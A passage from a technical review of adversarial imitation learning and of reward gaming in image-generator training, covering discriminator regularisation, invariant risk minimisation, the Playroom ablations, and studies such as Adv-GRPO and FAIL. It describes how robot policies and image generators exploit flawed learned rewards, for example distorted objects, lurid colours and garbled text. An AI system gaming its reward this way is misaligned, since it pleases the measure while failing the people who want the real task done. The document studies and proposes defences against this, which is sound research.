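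The agents learned reasonable policies on three simple simulated tasks from images of 50 by 50 pixels, and reversing the gradient was essential for good results on all three. If λ was too low, the features still revealed the domain, and if it was too high, they lost the information needed for an accurate reward. On a pendulum task, the method worked when the pendulum's colour changed but failed when the camera angle did, apparently because too little useful information remained.

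The behaviour itself may reveal the domain, which makes this trade-off hard to avoid. Suppose half the recordings in the demonstrators' domain show an expert with the block in the air 95% of the time, and half show a non-expert who never lifts it. The block would then be in the air in 47.5% of that domain's frames but only 10% of the agent's. A representation with no information about the domain would have to exclude the block's height. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, make this objection to methods that match the distribution of features across domains, because the feature that matters may be more common in one domain than another.

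TRAIL partly avoids this problem because it compares only frames in which the task has barely begun. Żołna and colleagues also tried the features from gradient reversal and found that these didn't adequately prevent spurious associations in their robot tasks.

### Requiring the same rule in every setting

*Invariant risk minimisation* uses differences between sources of data to identify spurious features. Suppose 80% of cow photographs from one country and 90% from another have a green background. The background can be identified as spurious because its link with cows varies between the countries, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the standard practice of mixing the photographs together discards this information.

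They look for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every setting. Their practical version adds a penalty to the loss for each setting e:

Σ_e [ L_e(f) + λ · (dL_e(w · f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here f is the classifier's output as log-odds, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. If making the output more or less confident would reduce the loss in one setting, the derivative isn't zero and the classifier is penalised.

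In an invented example, a shadow appears in 80% of expert frames and 20% of agent frames in one recording session, and in 60% and 40% in another. A discriminator trained on both sessions together gives the shadow log-odds of 0.85, which is too low for the first session and too high for the second. The derivatives are −0.085 for the first session and +0.085 for the second. With λ at 50, minimising the loss plus the penalty reduces the shadow's log-odds to about 0.04. A lifted block that is equally informative in both sessions incurs no penalty once the discriminator has weighted it correctly.

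Ovinnikov and Buhmann applied this penalty to the discriminators of GAIL and AIRL. Their main assumption is that the training data come from different settings. They argue that demonstrations from several sources meet this assumption, and so does a memory of recordings from earlier versions of the policy. They also say the settings don't need explicit labels. But in the shadow example, if the penalty were computed on the two sessions together, the two derivatives would cancel. The penalty would be exactly zero, and the method could no longer detect that the shadow is unreliable.

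In simulated locomotion, the penalty scored higher than both no regularisation and a gradient penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. GAIL's score on a four-legged robot rose from 2,163 to 4,291 with one learning algorithm, close to the expert's 4,304, but only from 18 to 26 with another, so a few of the 15 wins were very small. These discriminators received descriptions of the robot's body, and the researchers planted no spurious feature, so better scores don't show that the discriminators stopped using one.

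A simple navigation task tested the idea more directly, because the experts reached the target through different intermediate goals. The regularised agent beat the unregularised one in 16 of 32 cases, across four penalty strengths, four numbers of discriminator updates and both methods, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit. They leave images, and a firmer link between spurious features and reward hacking, to future work.

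Theoretical results also give reasons for caution about invariant risk minimization. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) derives conditions on the training settings under which a predictor uses only the invariant features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that a linear version of the method can miss the invariant predictor even with infinitely many settings. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, varied the strength of the spurious correlations from one training set to another because the method relies on such variation.

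A robotics group with one gripper and one camera would have to create that variation too. If the demonstrators' gripper is always dark and the agent's is always light, the shade predicts equally well in every environment whether a demonstrator or the agent was acting. Invariant risk minimisation would then keep the shade as a stable feature.

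## What happens when the methods are combined

Augmentation, language matching and constraining sets each leave gaps that another might fill. But two methods can also fix the same fault, and then the second adds little. Checking for this overlap takes a separate run for each combination.

### Lifting a block among spare blocks

Żołna and colleagues did those runs for augmentation and constraining sets. The task was lifting with the spare blocks on the table, and all the agents used early stopping. Each score is again the best reward, out of 200, in the first 12 hours.

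| Discriminator | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraining sets | about 5 | about 30 |
| Constraining sets | about 10 | about 180 |

Augmentation alone raised the score by about 25 points and constraining sets alone by about 5. An agent with both scored about 180, far more than the 35 or so it would have scored if the two effects had added up. The two methods had been roughly interchangeable on plain lifting, but on this slightly harder task each worked much better with the other.

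The task's scoring probably exaggerates the jump. An agent that can't quite grasp the block scores close to zero and one that can scores close to the maximum, so a modest improvement in the discriminator could greatly raise an agent's score. The figures are also approximate and come from a single simulated task, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be luck.

The way the two methods work suggests that both are needed here because spare blocks make each starting layout far more distinctive, though Żołna and colleagues don't give a reason. The robot's work area is 35 cm square. If we divide it into 100 squares of 3.5 cm, a single block has 100 possible positions, and 100 random demonstrations would cover about 63 of them. More often than not, an agent's episode would start with the red block roughly where some demonstration had it. Three blocks have 970,200 possible arrangements, and 100 demonstrations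 cover about 0.01% of them. A discriminator that has memorised the demonstrated layouts can then reject nearly every frame from the agent.

Augmentation can't prevent this alone, because cropping and rotation move all three blocks together. The constraining sets target the arrangement directly, but they contain only the first 10 frames of each demonstration, or 1,000 demonstration images. Without augmentation, a large network could memorise those images as exceptions. It would satisfy the constraint by scoring them no higher than the agent's early frames, but still use the layout in the rest of the episode. The network could also memorise coincidences that appear only in later frames, such as the exact pixels of the arm in one pose. Augmentation makes both kinds of memorising harder, because the network rarely receives the same image twice.

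This explanation is an interpretation, but it would be easy to test. Żołna and colleagues checked the discriminator's scores on held-out demonstrations only for versions trained with augmentation. If the explanation is right, a discriminator trained with constraining sets but no augmentation would fail that check. It would satisfy the constraint on the early frames in those sets, but score the later frames of held-out demonstrations far below those of its training demonstrations.

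### How the Playroom discriminator divided the work

The Playroom discriminator combined augmentation with language matching. Its training loss was

L = L_match + 0.01 · L(D)

where L(D) is the usual GAIL loss. The Playroom group explain in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* that they relied mainly on matching to shape the discriminator's representation, and reduced the weight of the adversarial loss for that reason.

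The factor of 0.01 has different effects in different layers. The lower layers, which process the image and the instruction, receive both losses. If the two losses have gradients of equal size there, the adversarial loss accounts for about 1% of the total. The upper layers, which combine the summaries over time and compute D, receive only the adversarial loss. With plain gradient descent, a factor of 0.01 would slow their training a hundredfold. But the group used Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients:

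update = −η · m / √v

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Multiplying the loss by 0.01 multiplies both m and √v by 0.01, so the update hardly changes. The upper layers therefore learn about as fast as they would without the scaling, using features shaped mostly by matching.

The separation isn't complete. The matching gradient should shrink as the network gets better at matching, and if it fell to a hundredth of the adversarial gradient, the two losses would influence the lower layers equally. The upper layers also receive more than 6,000 numbers for each second of video, which leaves plenty of room for incidental details.

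Augmentation and matching plausibly help each other. Random crops and rotations make it harder for the matching head to memorise which instruction belongs to which episode, and matching directs the network towards the toy that the instruction names, which augmentation can't do. This is an inference from how the methods work, because the group never ran them separately in the discriminator.

### Features that the adversarial loss does not train

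A stricter design does not use the adversarial loss to train the image features at all. Żołna and colleagues tried two such designs from *Visual Imitation with a Minimal Adversary* (Reed, Aytar and colleagues, 2018). Both use a very small discriminator. One takes its features from a fixed image network with random weights, and the other takes them from the agent's critic.

The discriminator's small size limits how much it can memorise. A linear classifier with 50 inputs, for example, can reproduce arbitrary labels on at most 51 images, so in general it can't pick out 100 layouts from thousands of others. Both designs performed satisfactorily on plain lifting but worse with the spare blocks. Random features still gave reasonable results with the spare blocks, whether or not the agent's training episodes started from demonstrated layouts.

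Critic features carry a risk that random features avoid, because the critic learns to predict the discriminator's reward. If the discriminator starts to reward particular layouts, training will push the critic to represent those layouts, and the critic's features will make them easier for the discriminator to use.

#### Contrastive features

C-LAIfO, the method that Giammarino and colleagues tested on videos with different lighting, builds on *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023), in which the policy, critic and discriminator share one encoder. The critic's loss trains the encoder to keep information that predicts reward, and the contrastive loss trains it to drop whatever the random alterations change. The discriminator's loss updates only the discriminator, so the adversarial loss in the Playroom formula would have a weight of 0 in the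 shared layers instead of 0.01. It still affects those layers indirectly, through the reward that the critic predicts.

The encoder also trains only on the agent's recordings, whereas the Playroom group applied matching only to human recordings. Since the encoder trains without demonstrations, it can't learn a feature merely because that feature identifies the expert.

The parts of C-LAIfO depended on each other. Without the critic's gradient, the method failed even on the easiest difference in lighting. The earlier method, which lacks the contrastive loss, did far worse than C-LAIfO even with the same alterations. C-LAIfO also did poorly without alterations, probably because the contrastive loss then compares each clip with an identical copy, and the encoder can't learn from it to ignore anything.

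This resembles the result with the spare blocks, but the comparison is less clean because the group tested C-LAIfO without alterations only on an easier lighting difference. On a larger visual difference, C-LAIfO scored 509 and the earlier method 206, with wide variation between runs.

#### Frozen pretrained features

A pretrained encoder supplies features that neither the discriminator nor the critic has influenced. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) builds a robot reward on a frozen general-purpose image network, DINOv3, and a frozen pretrained language encoder. The model receives two camera images, each 512 pixels square, and DINOv3 represents each image as 1,024 patches with 384 numbers per patch. A trainable layer reduces each patch's 384 numbers to 4, and a small network combines the result with the instruction to compute a score s.

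Krack and colleagues did not train this network adversarially. They took pairs of moments from 24 simulated tasks, used the simulator's true reward to determine which moment was better, and trained the network to rank it higher:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(s_better − s_worse) / τ))

With τ set to 2, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the better moment scores 2 points higher, and 1.31 when it scores 2 points lower. Knowing that a frame came from an expert reduces this loss only to the extent that experts' frames have higher rewards. The method therefore avoids the main weakness of GAIL, but it requires a true reward during training, which GAIL was designed to work without.

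The group conclude that their model doesn't overfit to individual pixels, because after training in simulation it gave sensibly shaped rewards for a real robot picking up a cube. But they recorded only expert attempts on the real robot and had no true reward for comparison, so we can't tell whether a failed attempt would have scored low. The model ranked 51% of pairs correctly on closing a drawer, a task left out of training, compared with 93% on opening one. The group attribute most of the drop to the simulator's reward for closing, which is nearly all-or-nothing. On expert attempts alone, the model's rank correlation with the true reward fell only from 0.94 for opening to 0.72 for closing.

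The protection probably comes more from the ranking loss than from the frozen encoder. DINOv3's patches preserve object positions, which is partly why Krack and colleagues chose them. A GAIL discriminator with the same architecture would have 4,096 numbers per image after its first layer, enough for even a linear classifier to pick out 100 block layouts.

Frozen features can also lack detail that a task needs. The evidence for this comes mostly from robot policies. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), freezing DINOv2, the previous version of the encoder, cut average success on a set of manipulation tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%, which was no better than training an image network from scratch.

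*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) reports that a frozen DINOv2 encoder helped agents when the surroundings looked different from those in training. On one such test, agents using DINOv2 features succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 52% for agents that learned their own features, with or without augmentation. Two other frozen encoders reached at most 47% and 35%, so the choice of encoder mattered more than freezing itself.

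Discriminators don't necessarily benefit from a stronger encoder either. *Enhancing Autoregressive Video Generation via Representation Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found that a small DINOv2 encoder gave the best overall balance for a video generator's discriminator, possibly because larger ones discard local details of appearance. (Frozen DINOv2 features also feed some reward discriminators for image generators, as in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026).)

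#### Limiting how the learned score enters the reward

Krack and colleagues added a further safeguard when they trained policies. The robot received a true success signal from the simulator, plus a shaping term based on the learned score φ:

F = γ · φ(next state) − φ(current state)

Like the change in utility in the DeepMind team's 2022 reward model, this term gives no reward for standing still, and the gains and losses from moving back and forth cancel (ignoring discounting). In theory, errors in φ can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. This guarantee is only approximate here because φ depends on camera images, which may not show the whole scene.

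The group trained policies on eight tasks. Most tasks required either this shaped reward or the simulator's own detailed reward, and the success signal alone was enough for only some. The robot didn't learn the assembly task with any of the rewards. Because the robot always received a correct success signal alongside the learned score, the experiment doesn't show how well that score would work as the only reward.

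Giammarino and colleagues also combined a learned reward with a true one, on tasks for a simulated robot hand, by adding −ln(1 − D) to the true reward at every step. Unlike shaping, this rewards an agent for staying in a state that the discriminator scores too highly. On a door-opening task with different lighting, the return was 165 with C-LAIfO and 106 with the earlier method.

### The Playroom ablations

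The Playroom group tested several combinations on the simplified put-it-on-the-bed task, using 40,498 human episodes preselected for success and the program that detects which object is on the bed.

| Training | Performance on the bed task |
|---|---|
| GAIL with regularisation | No better than an untrained agent |
| Cloning | Put objects on the bed, apparently at random |
| Cloning and GAIL, without regularisation | Reasonable |
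| Cloning with auxiliary losses | As good as cloning and GAIL, or better |
| Cloning and GAIL, with regularisation | Best |

A regularised discriminator was not enough to teach the task from scratch. The group concluded that GAIL was better at improving existing behaviour than at creating it. One likely reason is that their agents discounted delayed rewards heavily. The main agents had a discount factor of 0.9 and took 15 actions a second, so a reward one second away counted for 21% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 0.04%. If the group used the same settings here, an untrained agent would have needed useful feedback at almost every step. The block-lifting agents of Żołna and colleagues learned without cloning, but they had demonstrations in their memory and a much smaller space to explore.

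*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* is inconsistent about whether the failed agent was regularised. The text and the caption of the results figure describe it as regularised, but the table of agents lists it without auxiliary losses. The agent's label, G·A, follows the paper's convention of adding an A for auxiliary losses, so the table is probably wrong. If the table is right, the agent was plain GAIL, and the experiment doesn't show whether a regularised discriminator could have taught the task alone.

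Human raters judged whether each agent had carried out recorded human instructions across the full range of Playroom tasks. Each agent also took six scripted tests, three on moving or handling objects and three on answering questions. The last two columns give the average score on each set of three.

| Agent | Success judged by people | Movement tests | Question tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 20.12% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
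| With auxiliary losses | 37.28% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| With GAIL added | 46.80% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| With setter replay added | 57.02% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The auxiliary losses added the most, about 17 percentage points. GAIL added nearly 10 more, helping with movement but not with questions. That makes sense because the discriminator receives one second of video, which is often enough to show a solver picking up the right toy but rarely enough to check how many toys are in the room.

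Raters judged around 10,000 episodes per agent, which gives margins of error of about one percentage point. But the group trained each agent only twice and used the scripted tests to pick one of the two runs, so these margins leave out most of the variation between training runs.

Agents trained with GAIL succeeded more often than those trained without it, but they were worse at predicting what people did in held-out recordings. On the movement tests, scores rose faster with GAIL than without it as the training data grew from 34,000 to 548,000 episodes. More data may have made it harder for the discriminator to memorise recordings, but it also gave the agent better cloned behaviour to start from.

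#### What setter replay may have changed

In ordinary training, one copy of the agent, the setter, wrote instructions for another, the solver. Early on, many of these instructions were impossible to carry out. With *setter replay*, half the episodes recreated a room from the human recordings and replayed the human setter's actions, so the solver received a person's instruction.

The group introduced replayed episodes to avoid wasting early training, but they may also have helped the discriminator. The room and instruction in these episodes come from the same collection as the demonstrations, so the discriminator can't use either to tell that the solver is an agent. Żołna and colleagues did much the same when they started the agent's episodes from demonstrated block layouts, and GAIL improved a great deal. The extra 10 percentage points in the Playroom could come from either effect.

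#### What the comparisons leave open

None of these runs isolates the effect of regularising the discriminator. Both GAIL agents in the human evaluation had a regularised discriminator. On the bed task, regularised training added auxiliary losses to the policy together with language matching and augmentation to the discriminator. No run regularised only the discriminator or only the policy.

Subtracting the gain that the auxiliary losses gave to cloning alone may not reliably estimate the discriminator's share, because it assumes that the effects are additive. The same assumption would have predicted a score of 35 instead of 180 for the blocks.

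The group didn't measure reward gaming either. On the bed task, they had both a learned reward and a program that detected success, so a plot of the two over training would have shown whether the reward ever rose while success fell.

### The missing two-by-two experiment

The bed task would suit a proper test because a program can score it. The experiment needs four discriminators: one with neither method, one with augmentation, one with language matching and one with both. All four agents would use cloning and the same auxiliary losses in the policy. Repeating the set without those losses would show whether a regularised discriminator can make up for an unregularised policy. Five training runs for each version would make 40 runs in total.

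Removing the matching loss has two effects. The lower layers lose information about the instruction, and the adversarial loss, which previously had little influence on them, becomes the only loss that trains them. Testing a version with the lower layers frozen at random weights would help to separate these effects. If it did as well as the version with matching, the benefit of matching would come mainly from preventing the adversarial loss from shaping the lower layers' features.

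Each run should record true success, the learned reward and the discriminator's scores on held-out demonstrations. The Playroom group remarked that low held-out scores predicted poor agents, but this evidence is anecdotal. Forty runs would show how reliable that prediction is, and whether augmentation or matching keeps the scores higher.

Measuring gaming takes one more step, because a co-trained discriminator keeps changing, so its rewards from different weeks of training aren't comparable. Researchers could freeze a copy of each of the four discriminators and train further policies against it. If the reward kept rising after true success had started to fall, the policy would be gaming the discriminator. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this, because they show only what people do. A discriminator trained with matching might score every demonstration correctly and still give too much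 reward to an agent that just stands and looks at the right toy.

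## Reward gaming by image generators

An image generator controls every pixel, so reinforcement learning can find and exaggerate any incidental detail that the reward model overrates. This makes image generation a direct test of how well a learned reward resists gaming.

A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, the reward model scores each image, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Each image's weight in the update is

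A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four images score 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.34, the last has a weight of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The weights would be the same if the top score were 0.301, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. So when the images in a group are about equally good, a tiny bias in the reward model towards strong colours can decide what the generator learns. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count over 200 papers on GRPO for generators since mid-2025 and consider visual reward models especially prone to gaming.

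### Four rewards for Janus-Pro

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, with four different rewards:

- HPS, a model of which images people prefer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a language model with image input that judges whether the picture matches the prompt
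- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well. Training on the detector or on ORM did the reverse. The HPS images had lurid colours, while the other two rewards produced plain scenes with the object in the middle. Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier, but the colours stayed unrealistic.

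Distorted objects appeared under all four rewards. The examples include misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why the rewards allowed this, the group collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean and a distorted image for the same prompt. They measured each reward model's accuracy as how often it scored the clean image higher, counting a tie as half.

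| Reward model | Meant to measure | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | Beauty | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | Match with prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | Requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
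| UnifiedReward | Quality and match | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | Absence of distortion | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Reward models with similar accuracies can fail in different ways. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in over 70% of pairs, so distorting an object would usually not lower the reward of a generator trained on them. When their scores did differ, the clean image scored higher about three-quarters of the time. HPS never gave a tie, but it did little better than chance. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score gave the distorted image the higher score more often than chance would explain, so training on either could encourage distortion.

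HPS and Aesthetic Score build on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and ImageReward builds on BLIP, a similar network. The training of CLIP and BLIP resembles the Playroom's language matching loss on a far larger scale, but the reward models built on them still don't detect distortion reliably. Captions rarely mention that a racket has the right shape, so a network can match captions well without representing such details.

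### A reward for undistorted images

The group's remedy, ArtifactReward, is a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully worded question. They started by asking whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. A program then repeatedly rewrote the question to improve the answers on about 200 labelled images. One resulting version asks about lighting, placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

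R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

Hong and colleagues added this to each of the four rewards and retrained Janus-Pro. GPT-4o rated the realism of the resulting images on the WISE benchmark.

| Training reward | Small model | Small model, with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large model, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3550 | – | 0.5470 | – |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.4745 | 0.6605 |
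| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.5170 | 0.6295 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5800 | 0.6355 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5697 | 0.6470 |

Realism improved in every case. For the small model trained on HPS, it rose from 0.4515 to 0.5760, but the aesthetic rating fell from 0.6115 to 0.5470, probably because the colours became less vivid.

Every reward in the table made the small model's images more realistic than they were before training, so the distortions came alongside a real improvement. Gaming is clearest in the large model, where training on HPS or on the detector alone made the images less realistic than before. Perhaps the large model started with fewer faults that these rewards could correct.

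ArtifactReward is also a frozen reward, and it ranked 39 of the 202 pairs wrongly. It helped over one training run in these experiments, but with longer training the generator could learn to produce images that ArtifactReward overrates.

### More votes and altered images

A larger and more varied training set should leave fewer details for a generator to exploit. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model on about five million human votes on images from more than 100 generators. They randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and added pixel noise, much as Żołna and colleagues did for their robot arms.

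The resulting reward was still open to gaming. When the group trained FLUX.2, a strong open generator, on this reward alone, the reward kept rising while the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, the best of five saved versions won only 51% of comparisons with the original FLUX.2. The group didn't train a preference model without the alterations, so the alterations may have helped, but they didn't prevent gaming.

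More votes did help when the group combined the preference reward with checklists of each prompt's requirements. The win rate against the original FLUX.2 was 54% with a preference model trained on 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000 and 64% with all the votes. But an audit of 205 failures from the last of these runs found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt was for a drawing.

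The group built detectors for both exploits and used them as vetoes. If z is the normalised preference reward and v is 1 when a detector finds an exploit (otherwise 0), the reward becomes

z − v · max(z, 0)

An image with z = 1.5 and garbled text gets 0. An image with z = −0.5 keeps its −0.5, and an image without garbled text earns nothing extra. Using the detectors as an additional reward gave a win rate of only 53%, compared with 63% for the veto. Ban and colleagues explain that an additional reward gives the generator a new target to exploit.

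However, the version with vetoes did no better overall than the one without detectors. It won more comparisons through clean text and faithfulness to the prompt, but fewer through composition and style. Averaging the weights of the two versions raised the win rate to 66%. In blind votes by real users, the averaged model scored 69 rating points above the original FLUX.2.

### Retraining the reward against reference images

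Someone has to notice an exploit before anyone can build a detector for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists a more automatic defence, which is to keep updating the reward model against the generator. Adv-GRPO, introduced by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, is a version of this. They noticed that existing reward models give many high-quality images low scores, so they used such images as positive examples.

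Their generator was Stable Diffusion 3, and one of their rewards was PickScore, a preference model built on CLIP. Another generator, Qwen-Image, supplied eight reference images per prompt. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train the generator with GRPO to raise its PickScore.
2. Compare the average score of the generated images with that of the reference images. If the generated images score higher, treat this as a sign of gaming and retrain PickScore as a discriminator, with the references as positives and the generated images as negatives.

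Training changes only the last two layers of PickScore's image network. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as GAIL, so PickScore becomes a co-trained reward once the average crosses the threshold.

A second version keeps DINOv2's features frozen and trains a small classification head on them to tell references from generated images. The head scores both a summary of the whole image and a random selection of patches, and the reward is

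R = 0.7 · R_global + 0.3 · R_local

where R_local is the average over the selected patches. The local term lets the head respond to fine detail, but averaging dilutes a small flaw. Suppose the head gives the whole image and nine of ten patches a score of 1, and gives the tenth patch, which shows a mangled hand, −3. R_local is then 0.6, and the total falls only from 1 to 0.88.

Expert raters compared the results with those from the original Stable Diffusion 3 and from Flow-GRPO, which trains the same generator on a fixed reward. Each comparison covered 100 prompts.

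| Adv-GRPO's reward | Compared with | Criterion | Adv-GRPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore | Original generator | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO on text accuracy | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Text accuracy | Original generator | Match with prompt | 77.6% |
| DINO head | Original generator | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO head | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | Image quality | 66.3% |
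| DINO head | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO head | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Image quality | 93.5% |

The PickScore comparison with Flow-GRPO is good evidence that co-training produces better images. The two methods reached almost the same PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, but raters judged the co-trained version's images better 70% of the time.

The text-accuracy results provide little evidence about co-training, because that reward comes from a program that reads the text in an image and can't be retrained. Mao and colleagues instead added a fixed reward for similarity to the reference images. The 93.5% figure is also hard to interpret, because Flow-GRPO on PickScore had made image quality worse than the original generator's. The comparison with DINO similarity is more informative because both methods use DINO features. Raters preferred the images produced by training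 a head on those features to recognise generated images over those produced by rewarding closeness to a reference image.

The DINO head also improved scores on measures that it wasn't trained on. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and the score for whether the requested objects appear rose from 0.61 to 0.69. A generator that had only learned to fool the head would be unlikely to improve on both.

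Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. Compared with the original generator, training on PickScore still tends to lower image quality, and training on text accuracy slightly harms aesthetics.

### A frozen and a co-trained reward from the same data

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, made a closer comparison of frozen and co-trained rewards. They fine-tuned FLUX.1, an earlier generator in the FLUX family, on 13,000 images from a stronger Google model, with one image per prompt. They trained the frozen reward model to score these images above FLUX.1's own, then stopped updating it. The co-trained reward model had the same architecture, but they kept updating it on the generator's latest images.

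The generator was trained in two ways. One uses the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, which indicates how to change each pixel to raise the reward. The other uses only the reward's value, as GAIL does. The table gives scores for prompt following (UniGen) and for human preference as estimated by HPSv3, which was not used in this training.

| Training | Steps | UniGen | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
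| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
| Frozen reward, slope | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
| Frozen reward, slope | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
| Co-trained reward, slope | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| Frozen reward, value only | 50 | 55.81 | 8.03 |
| Co-trained reward, value only | 400 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

Training the generator on the gradient of a frozen reward helped briefly, but by 400 steps the images were worse than after supervised fine-tuning alone, even though the reward had risen. The co-trained reward produced clear gains over the same period, which supports the claim that co-training corrects flaws in the reward as the generator begins to exploit them. However, the co-trained method also keeps adding expert images to the generator's training as examples of perfect output, which may explain part of the difference.

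Co-training didn't keep training stable indefinitely. The version that uses only the reward's value collapsed after about 450 steps. Leaving out the few images that had drifted unusually far from the original model let it train for 800 steps without collapsing. The version that follows the reward's gradient was slower but was still improving at 2,000 steps.

The choice of features also mattered when the generator was trained on the reward's gradient. A discriminator on DINOv3 features gave the lowest UniGen score, 60.65, compared with 62.70 for one built from FLUX.1 itself. Ma and colleagues suggest that the DINOv3 discriminator's gradient is easier to exploit and that the discriminator suffers from not receiving the prompt. The gap disappeared when training used only the reward's value. Frozen features may therefore offer less protection when the generator is trained using each pixel's exact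 effect on the score.

Ma and colleagues also added the co-trained reward to a frozen one, HPSv3. Training on the gradient of HPSv3 alone gave a UniGen score of 58.50, and adding co-training raised it to 60.88. The HPSv3 score also rose, from 12.21 to 12.94. They describe this as solving reward hacking. That seems too strong, because HPSv3 alone gave about the same UniGen score as supervised fine-tuning, and the combination scored lower than co-training without HPSv3.

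### What co-training leaves open

Mao and colleagues say that their reward can largely avoid gaming. Their results and those of Ma and colleagues support the narrower claim that retraining can close a loophole only if the exploit is rare among the reference images. If Qwen-Image also draws mangled hands, a discriminator trained on its images is unlikely to learn to penalise this flaw.

Retraining also rewards incidental traits of the references. If they are slightly warmer in colour, warmth raises the reward whether or not anyone wants it. Mao and colleagues used this effect deliberately in another experiment. They replaced the references with anime or science-fiction images, and the generator adopted the new style. This is useful for choosing a style, but the generator copies accidental differences from how someone collected the references just as readily.

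A colour difference between the classes probably does less damage in image generation than in robot imitation, as Żołna and colleagues suspected, because it disappears once the generator makes its pictures warmer. The generator still does some unwanted imitation and may improve more slowly on things people care about.

Another result in the appendix of Mao and colleagues' paper makes the success of co-training harder to judge. They report that generated images outscored the references throughout training, which they treat as a possible sign of gaming. The generated images may have been better than the references, or the retraining may not have fully corrected the reward. Reward scores can't distinguish between these explanations, so the evidence for co-training comes mostly from the human comparisons.

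### Limiting how far the generator moves

A frozen discriminator can work if the generator's images stay close enough to those the discriminator trained on. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* trains a discriminator once, on frozen DINOv2 features, to separate real photographs from the original generator's images. It then trains the generator on this reward, with a KL penalty that discourages it from departing from its original distribution. For SiT, one of the four generators in the study, FID without the usual sampling aids fell from 9.38 to 2.62. Scores from four human-preference models also improved, though training used none of them.

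The pretrained features were essential, as a discriminator with the same architecture but trained from scratch gave the worst results, despite 95% accuracy on validation images. That accuracy suggests that it had found systematic differences and hadn't just memorised its training set, but those differences evidently didn't help improve the pictures. Similarly, a discriminator could recognise every new robot recording by the gripper's shade.

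Frozen features didn't prevent reward gaming at high reward weights. At ten times the original weight relative to the KL penalty, the generator collapsed onto a narrow set of high-scoring images. Adding a small gradient penalty to the discriminator prevented this and gave better results than the original weight. At forty times the original weight, the generator overfitted to the reward again. The method also can't correct faults that DINOv2 doesn't represent.

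Mao and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too blunt. They report that it blocks improvement when it is too strong and fails to stop gaming when it is too weak. Adding one to Flow-GRPO cut its PickScore from 22.82 to 21.84, barely above the original generator's 21.70. But any method that prevents gaming should lower the score that the generator was exploiting, so the drop alone doesn't show that the penalty failed. Mao and colleagues also judged the images worse, but their human comparisons didn't include Flow-GRPO with the penalty.

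*GARDO* (2025) explains that penalising a generator for leaving its original distribution discourages exploits, but equally discourages good images that the original generator rarely made. Liu and colleagues describe GARDO as applying an extra penalty only to images on which the reward model is uncertain, and gradually updating the generator used for comparison. This should help with exploits that are unfamiliar to the reward model, but it would miss a distorted image that the reward model confidently scores too high.

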